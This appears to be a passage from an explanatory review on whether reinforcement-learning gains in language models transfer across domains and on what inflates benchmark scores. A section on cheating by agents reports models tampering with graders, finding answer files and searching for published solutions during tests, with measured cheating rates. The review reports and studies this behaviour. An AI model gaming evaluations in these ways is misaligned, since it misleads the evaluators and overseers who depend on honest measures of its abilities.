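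The most striking evidence for elicitation comes from experiments by Shao and others, described by Cheng and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning raised mathematics scores even though the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Such rewards can't teach a model correct mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability the model already had. The effect was large in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Many of the transfer experiments, including those by Huan and colleagues and by the Surge AI team, used Qwen models, so some of the transfer they found might have appeared after almost any reinforcement learning.

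A gain from elicitation can still be very valuable. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 256 times and keep a program that passes, but someone who wants legal advice can't tell which of 256 answers is right. For that person, a model that goes from answering a question correctly 1% of the time to 90% has in effect gained a new ability.

### Learning to combine skills

Elicitation can't easily explain how a model learns to do something it almost never managed before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of learning in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform a piece of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on chains of two functions.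 The test chains used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

A copy of the model that practised only single functions got about 90% of them right, but under 25% of chains of two and almost no chains of three. Applying one function after another with the same accuracy would have solved about $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of the chains of three, so the main difficulty was combining the functions. Practice on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. Imitating correct solutions to the same two-function problems barely helped with longer chains.

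The ability to combine steps also carried over to Countdown, the number game. After practising chains of text functions, a model solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty, although it had never practised combining steps in Countdown. The ability carried over only if Yuan and colleagues had first taught the model the basic Countdown skills. These skills did not transfer with the strategy, which may be why the same training helps in one subject and not in another.

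These results also suggest why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities. Their base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning could add little. Reinforcement learning did raise pass@k substantially on long chains of functions, where the base model failed even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues add that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide such gains.

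Other experiments also found that practicing skills separately is rarely enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. Practice on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 74% on chains of three problems, compared with 46% after training on the original, separate problems.

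*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had already seen worked examples of chains of two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each step. This is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but the models' different starting points may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some chains of two, so it sometimes received a reward. A model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from.

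Combining skills also has limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Their success rate on new combinations of familiar features rose from almost zero to 60–70%, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### When a learned strategy disappears

A model can learn a good strategy and then abandon it on slightly different problems. Pang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* by asking a model to run functions backwards. The model sees a function's code and an output made of digits, and has to find several inputs that produce that output. For example, a function might replace each digit with its difference from the next one, comparing the last digit to the first. If the output is 22, the two input digits must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct.

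Pang and Wang distinguish two strategies. In derivation, the model works out most of the digits from the function's rules, as in the example. In enumeration, it guesses whole inputs and checks them one at a time. They used another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to label the strategy in each answer, and its labels matched their own on 96 of 100 samples.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers required. On six new functions with the same kind of problem, it scored about 90% and used derivation 85% of the time. They then made the problems harder in four ways:

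- asking for three to six answers, where accuracy stayed above 80%
- giving longer outputs
- doing both of these at once
- using functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input, where accuracy fell to 6%

On the last three, the model used derivation less than half the time. In most failures, it kept guessing until it reached its length limit. A lack of ability doesn't fully explain this, because the model did derive answers on the familiar problems. Pang and Wang also found signs that the model settled on a strategy too early. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would derive or guess, using its internal activity at the start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the function.

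As a remedy, they replaced half of the training problems with ones that have a single correct answer. These problems resemble the tests less, because every test requires several answers, and the replacement did not noticeably change accuracy on the familiar problems. The effect was largest on the functions that change the length.

| Result on length-changing functions | Original training | Half single-answer problems |
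|---|---|---|
| Answers that used derivation | 48% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 25% |
| Average accuracy over three runs | 5% | 22% |

The extra variety in the training data doesn't explain the improvement, because adding more functions with several answers did not help.

Pang and Wang explain the effect by how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. There are a million possible six-digit inputs. If 100 of them are correct, a random guess succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, but if only one is correct, it succeeds once in a million. Guessing therefore earns less reward on single-answer problems, and derivation has a larger advantage. To make this precise, let $p_t$ be the model's chance of eventually succeeding after step $t$, and let $R$ be the final reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

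$$R - p_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1} - p_t).$$

Pang and Wang prove that, averaged over many attempts, reinforcement learning credits each step by how much it raises the chance of success, even though it uses only the final reward. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 60% gets a credit of 0.4, while ruling out one wrong guess gets almost none.

They tested this account by reducing the length limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and, separately, by restricting which digits an answer could contain. Both changes should make guessing less rewarding. Both increased derivation, but neither matched the accuracy of the mixed training on the length-changing functions.

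Deriving answers more often, rather than guessing, probably explains only part of the gain from the mixed training. The original model scored 6% while deriving 48% of its answers, so its derived answers scored at most about 12.5% on average. If it had derived 92% of its answers with the same success, its accuracy would have been at most about 11.5%. Unless the problems on which it guessed were much easier, the rest of the rise to 25% must come from better derivations. Results from a mixture with three single-answer problems for every ordinary one support this. The model derived its answers even more often but was less accurate, because it made more calculation mistakes and sometimes gave too few answers.

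The mixed training also seemed to help with ordinary mathematics, but the evidence is weak. The average over six benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 39.8%, compared with 35.9% with the original training. Nearly 90% of the rise to 39.8% came from three competition tests with 100 problems in total, on which the model solved nine more.

The main result also comes from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because it could learn the task but could still fail at it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on the familiar problems, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps. The strategy may not collapse in the same way in a model for which the task is much easier.

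### Do two subjects push the parameters the same way?

Both elicitation and shared strategies describe what a model does. Another approach is to look at the parameter changes themselves. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. If a training step in domain $i$ moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance against the gradient $g_i$, the loss in domain $j$ becomes roughly

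$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A positive product $g_i \cdot g_j$ means that the step should help in both domains. To compare directions without regard to size, researchers divide by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}.$$

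The cosine between the gradients of domains $i$ and $j$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the cosine is 0.15, a small training step on domain $i$ lowers the loss in domain $j$ 15% as much as a step of the same size on domain $j$ would.

In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this measure to decide which domain to train a model on next. They took their problems from GURU's six domains, but used a different source for the science problems. Comparing full gradients would take too much computation, so they used only the gradients from the network's last four layers and compressed each one to 4,096 numbers, roughly preserving the angles between them. They kept a running average for each domain and calculated the cosine between every pair of averages.

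Nearly all the cosines were between −0.15 and 0.15. Random variation in the gradients pushes measured cosines towards zero, so the true alignment may be somewhat stronger. Questions about tables aligned best with the other domains, especially simulation and science. Mathematics and code had negative cosines with almost every other domain, and the most negative cosine was between mathematics and code.

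The rankings roughly matched the results when Yang and colleagues trained a separate model on each domain. Training on tables gave some of the largest gains in other domains, and training on mathematics gave the smallest. Tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, for example, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. This is only modest support, since agreement on the best and worst of six domains could be partly luck. The cosines also don't predict the size of the gains, and training on a domain whose gradients mostly oppose those of the others can still improve performance on them.

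Using the measure to choose training problems had a small but fairly consistent benefit. The table gives average accuracy over 14 benchmarks.

| How the method chose domains | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| By how much the model was learning in each | 32.1% | 28.5% |
| By learning and gradient alignment | 33.9% | 31.3% |

The last method gave mathematics and code less practice than random choice would have, but most of their scores still rose slightly. Yang and colleagues accept that the cosines don't explain this, and suggest that practice in other domains strengthened general problem-solving. A gradient predicts the effect of one small step, but gradients change over the many steps of training.

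Gradient alignment also can't explain why transfer often works in only one direction, because the cosine between two domains' gradients is the same whichever domain comes first. For Xi and colleagues' larger agent, training in the online shop improved performance in BabyAI, but training in BabyAI worsened performance in the shop. Something else must matter too, such as which skills the model already has in each domain.

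### A subject missing from pre-training

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly for a subject absent from the model's training. If transfer is only elicitation, training on other subjects should not help with the new one, because the model has no ability to elicit. If strategies transfer, training on other subjects should help as long as the model has the basic skills and the new subject requires the same strategy. The gradient alignment explanation gives no prediction until the gradients are measured.

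Evidence on elicitation's prediction is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that training on other domains improved models little on logic, simulation and tables, which they believe were rare in pre-training. But in Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points. The two teams used mostly the same problems but different models. Neither measured how much of each subject was in the pre-training data, so the subjects assumed to be rare may not have been.

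Yuan and colleagues ran a better test of the prediction about strategies. They gave functions meaningless names such as "func_16", whose definitions no model could have learned from internet text, which let them control exactly when their model learned each basic skill. Practice in combining some functions helped the model combine others it had never combined before. The same practice helped with Countdown, a number puzzle, only once the model knew the puzzle's basic skills. This supports the view that a strategy can transfer to new material, but not to a subject in which the model has no skills.

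Gradient alignment is hardest to test on a subject that is completely new to the model. If every attempt at a problem fails, no attempt is better than the others, and the reinforcement-learning gradient is zero. Yang and colleagues found that the base version of Llama3.2-3B never answered correctly in several domains, so they used a version that had already learned to follow instructions. In a new subject, worked examples or transfer from other subjects would have to produce the first correct answers before direct reinforcement learning could help.

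## How can a score rise without the ability it is meant to measure?

Transfer experiments use test scores to measure ability, so anything else that raises a score can look like transfer. A model may have seen the questions before or practised their format. Its developer may have published only the best of many results, or built a system that can do nothing except the test. Agents can also cheat. These problems inflate scores by very different amounts, and a check that catches one often misses the others.

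### Seeing the questions in advance

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because people post benchmark questions and solutions online and developers train on text from the internet. Developers usually search the training data for passages that match a test question and delete them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that this misses paraphrased questions and datasets built from a benchmark. Some teams now check for similar meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning. But a check on newly added tasks can't rule out that the model saw the test items in pre-training.

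A simple model shows how much contamination can add. Suppose a model can answer a share $a$ of new questions, a share $c$ of the test has leaked, and the model gets every leaked question right. Its expected score is $c + (1-c)a$, so contamination adds

$$c + (1-c)a - a = c(1-a).$$

The most direct way to measure this inflation is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The two sets were very similar. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

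The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. For a model that scores about 70%, chance can produce a gap of up to 3.6 points between tests of this size, so a small drop in one model could be due to chance. But scores in the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every model size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised it.

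The leading models of 2024 scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think these models could reason well enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. The formula supports this. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points and solved a little over half of the new problems. If it solved 55%, a leak of about 13% of the test would explain the loss. The same leak would add only 0.7 points to the score of a model that can solve 95% of new problems. GSM1k therefore can't show whether the leading developers kept GSM8K out of their training data, but it shows that any leak had little effect on their models' scores.

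Another method is to alter the original questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the altered ones. For GPT-4o the difference was negligible. The count of 21 overstates the evidence for contamination, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, most models would have scored higher on them even without having seen them in training.

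Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied across the 50 versions of the test, by about 12 points for one model and 15 for another. They took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could explain it. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best score on 50 tests of 100 questions will be about 18 points above its worst.

GSM-Symbolic reported its largest drop when an irrelevant clause was added to each question, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%. This was a real weakness in 2024 models, but it isn't evidence of contamination, because an irrelevant clause can easily distract a model that has never seen the question.

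Grade-school arithmetic is too easy to reveal much about current models, but the ARC-AGI puzzles provide some newer evidence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, keeps some of them private for official scoring. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that while solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the cells by the colours that ARC-AGI conventionally assigns to numbers, although the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. So the model had almost certainly trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

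Chollet and colleagues conclude that keeping a test private no longer prevents overfitting if its puzzles are too similar to the public ones. They can't tell how much overfitting raised scores, or whether any developer did it on purpose. This overfitting is a milder problem than a leak of the private puzzles, because the model still has to solve puzzles it hasn't seen.

### Practising the format

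A developer can raise a score by training on the same kind of question as the test, without using any actual test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much of the apparent progress in language models this explained. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers had begun to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pre-training. For each benchmark, they fitted

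$$A = \alpha\,\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in pre-training, $c_e$ is the point below which models only guess, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

They then gave every model the same extra training and fitted the equation again. For multiple-choice tests, this training used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

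| Test | Newer models' lead before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

About 93% of the lead on MMLU and 97% of the lead on GSM8K vanished, and what was left was not statistically significant.

ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense) help to distinguish practice from contamination. Testers normally don't show the model a list of options on these tests, but check which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones when scored this way, but led by 11 or 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. If the newer models had memorised the answers,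 they should have been ahead in both formats. On MMLU, their lead almost disappeared when the options were not listed. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing more.

For GSM8K the explanation is less clear, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as the test format. The older models may have caught up by gaining mathematical ability that the newer ones already had. In that case, the newer models' lead reflected a real difference in ability, but one that was easy to close with more training.

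The comparison also holds computing power constant. Developers have used more of it over time, and models built with more of it still scored higher after the extra training. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study can't show how much practice contributes to the scores of current reasoning models.

Practice can also make progress look sudden. Older models seemed to guess on MMLU until pre-training reached about $10^{22}$ operations, then improved quickly. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat guessing at about a twentieth of that computation. The smaller models already had some of the knowledge but couldn't use it in a multiple-choice test.

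Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this kind of practice cheating. They compare it to the altitude training some athletes did before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban that training, and other athletes later took it up. Their remedy is to give every model the same practice before comparing them.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. If a developer tests ten identical models and publishes only the best result, that result will exceed their true level by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With 27 models, the excess is about 2 standard errors.

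*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let companies test unreleased models privately and publish a rating only for the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

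Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect of luck, received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so this 17-point difference is unsurprising. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the highest rating among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1097 and 1059.

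LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. This is consistent with the 20-point estimate if the Cohere models had received fewer votes, since fewer votes mean a larger standard error. The simulations by Singh and colleagues gave larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena also points out that these gains depend on how different the simulated variants are.

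New votes remove the luck from the score, but the company still publishes the variant that Arena voters liked best. Voters may prefer that variant for its style even if another is more useful for most work. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the Arena's early replies avoided the problem that companies could pick a winner from dozens of models and hide the other scores.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests how narrow such gains can be. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena examples in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to the Arena itself, but it still clearly shows a large gain on one test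 with little transfer to others.

### Systems that can do only one test

In 2025, researchers built very small networks that did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI. The network in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) has 27 million parameters. Chollet and colleagues describe two even smaller ones, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
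| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 41% as published, 32% on hidden puzzles | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |

None of these systems can read a sentence, and they need a lot of preparation even for puzzles. CompressARC trains a network from scratch on each puzzle, so nothing it learns from one carries over to the next. The training takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card.

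The hidden-puzzle scores for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model come from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The drop from 41% to 32% could partly be chance, because the hidden sets contain only about a hundred puzzles. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* reports that the network's unusual design gave it little advantage over an ordinary network of similar size. Repeatedly refining its answers mattered much more. Most of its performance came from learning the evaluation puzzles themselves from their worked examples, and practice on other puzzles helped little.

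The Tiny Recursive Model has the same limitation. It receives an identifier for each puzzle along with the grid. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public version that scored 40%. Replacing the identifier with a blank or random one reduced its score to zero. The network can't attempt a new puzzle until somebody has trained it to associate an identifier with that puzzle. The 40% also depended on running the network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. With one attempt it scored 29.25%.

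These systems show that a system can score well on a benchmark without having general ability, even when the benchmark was designed to measure how well a system learns new skills. Language models that score well on ARC-AGI tend to score well on other benchmarks too, but that correlation is no reason to expect a specialised puzzle solver to be good at anything else.

The specialists' weakness is clearer on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average person solved about 77% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one study, and that about 75% of people solved a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in another. ARC-AGI-2 is therefore not much harder for people, but the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2.

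Specialised software can also raise a general model's score without changing the model. The company Poetiq wrote a program that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues note that each such program they have seen works in only one domain.

### Cheating by agents

Agents can sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, for example by finding the answer file or tampering with the grader. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

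These rates don't show how much cheating inflates scores on other benchmarks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured that inflation by checking the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions, which has much the same effect as contamination but happens during the test. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but didn't stop it.

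The lower figure may understate what the models can do, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. But an evaluator can't count a looked-up answer as evidence of the ability. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

### Gains that survive new questions

An inflated score can still reflect a real improvement. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it solved about as many of the new problems as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. No model lost more than 8 points on GSM1k, and any gains were small, so a model that led by well over 10 points on GSM8K would still have led on GSM1k. Most of the improvement in grade-school arithmetic up to 2024 was therefore real, even though some models' scores were a few points too high.

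The practice experiment also supports part of the ranking. After all the models had received the same extra training, computing power predicted their scores better than before, explaining 99% of the variance on MMLU instead of 94%. So the advantage of models with more pre-training did not come from familiarity with the format. Chollet and colleagues also cite a gold-medal result by AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model can't have memorised them, though it can have practised on many earlier ones.

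Practice on one kind of question still helps on a fresh or private test of the same kind. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after its developers made heavy use of artificially generated training data. It had learned to solve puzzles it had never seen, but that gives little reason to expect it to do well on a different kind of reasoning test.

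## Do gains carry over to unfamiliar tests and real work?

Fresh questions show whether a model has memorised answers, but a developer may still have trained it on thousands of similar questions. As a harder check, researchers have tested models on tasks that nobody is likely to have trained them for: an obscure card game, questions about future events, and ordinary office and freelance work. The best models have improved on all of these, in some cases within months, though most of their office and freelance work is still not good enough to use without corrections. It is harder to establish why they improved, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

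### Learning an obscure card game

Epoch AI built the benchmark EBR-bench from Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player builds a deck, explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. It chose the game partly because it is obscure enough that models have probably not memorised how to play it well. The game also needs very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a low score. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours to play.

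Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes the launch in July, when models played these five days 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could keep notes from one game to the next. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so they could experiment in the rest. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same at the end as at the beginning, far below the 20 objectives that one expert had reached.

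The models experimented very little with their decks. The strongest deck can score perhaps twice as much as the weakest. The main choices give 32 basic types of deck, but the models kept returning to a few. They also played individual turns badly. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

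On this test, the July models showed some transfer from earlier training but no sign of learning. Transfer would show up in the first game, before any practice, and learning would show up as a rise in scores from the first game to the last. Epoch AI guessed that new human players would reach between 0 and 8 objectives in their first game, mostly at the lower end, and expected the models to do better than many of them. Scores had also risen modestly over the previous year, because newer models played better from the start.

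Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models all the advice an experienced player could think of, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. If they had lacked only the right lessons, they should have gained much more. A later guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more, so the models were apparently better at following specific instructions than at applying general advice.

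Epoch AI concluded in July that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", but results on its Earthborne Rangers benchmark changed within three months. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one very strong card. The best human player in a study of 13 people had used the card the same way, while earlier models had used it without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI banned the card because it lets a player bypass most of the strategy the benchmark is supposed to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

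Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI measures this by comparing two separate runs. In one, the model plays ten games and only the last two count. In the other, it plays only two games, so it has to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the better counted score from the ten-game run minus the better score from the two-game run. Taking the better of two games adds some luck to both runs, so the effect should roughly cancel out. In July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

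The comparison with people is rough. Epoch AI can't erase a person's memory, so it compared people's last two games with their first two. The players knew their early games wouldn't count, which may have lowered their early scores and made them look like faster learners than they were.

The software around the models also affects the results. When the record of a run becomes too long for a model to hold, the software summarizes it. Summarizing earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. These effects are as large as most of the learning scores. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, concluded that the benchmark "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that a better set-up might have revealed more learning. The flat scores in July were therefore weak evidence that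 the models couldn't learn at all.

The later rise doesn't settle whether other training transferred to the game. Better general planning and note-taking would produce it, but so would training on similar card games, and Epoch AI thought in July that focused training could plausibly work. Models also started low partly because Epoch AI had looked for a game they were weak at, so the test can't show how well they do on unfamiliar tasks in general.

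Models have also improved quickly at other games, such as the deck-building video game Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the best models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Mantell and Stewart note that six months earlier, the best models struggled to win at all. Players have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so it is a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar material than Earthborne Rangers.

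ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that the player has to figure out, measures learning more directly by counting the actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels that Astra completed. If Astra failed the levels where it learned slowly, leaving them out would make it look like a faster learner than it was.

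### Forecasting the future

Contamination isn't a problem for questions about the future, because nobody knows the answers when the model is trained. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to estimate probabilities. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions that season, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions.

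In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the best bots by 20 points per question. By spring 2026, that lead had nearly disappeared.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. If the professionals gave probability $p$ to what actually happened on a yes-or-no question and the bots gave it probability $q$, the professionals' lead in points is

$$100 \ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

A lead of 20 points means $p$ is about 22% larger than $q$, for example 61% instead of 50%. Each comparison has only about a hundred questions, so a real difference of several points in either direction would be hard to detect.

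Some of the bots' success comes from software built specially for forecasting. In 2025, Metaculus found that the best practices included combining several forecasts and manually reviewing a bot's reasoning on past questions to improve its instructions. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers that autumn, concluded that when everyone uses frontier models, the software around the model makes a much larger difference.

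That conclusion concerns why some bots beat others in the same season. It doesn't explain why the bots as a group improved so much in a year. If every developer switches to a better model at the same time, all the bots may improve greatly, but the remaining differences between them will still come mostly from the software. Developers were already building special forecasting software in 2025, so its existence can't explain the change. Improvements to that software could explain it, and so could a larger field of entrants, because the best ten of many bots will usually be better than the best ten of a few.

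General models do fairly well with much less help. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports how general models combined with a news search service did in the Metaculus Cups, which are contests open to both people and bots.

| Contest | Model | Rank among all human entrants | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
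| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The ranks among all entrants make these models look better than they are, because most people answered few questions. Among the regulars, the models were slightly below the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved up considerably between its two contests, so the ranks depend a good deal on luck, the questions or small changes in set-up. The best bots were level with professionals in spring 2026, so newer models, special software and the averaging of ten bots' forecasts must together have added a lot, but these results don't show how much each one added. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a separate leaderboard that runs major models with one fixed prompt, so changes in its scores would better measure how much the models themselves have improved.

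Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap has likely closed since then.

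Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets and shows forecasters the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably did better. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have beaten most others, and equal scores on these questions are poor evidence of equal skill. The essay also notes that the institute's test for Cassi, a leading AI system, gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't rule out a modest difference.

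Forecasting has an advantage over EBR-bench as evidence because nobody selects the questions for being hard for AI, and they range over politics, business and science. But developers can still train models to forecast by using reinforcement learning on old questions whose answers are now known. The results show that models can apply what they know to new events, but not whether that ability came from training on other subjects or from practice at forecasting.

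### Predicting how long a task models can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. This length is the model's time horizon. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and they take much more work than a typical exam question.

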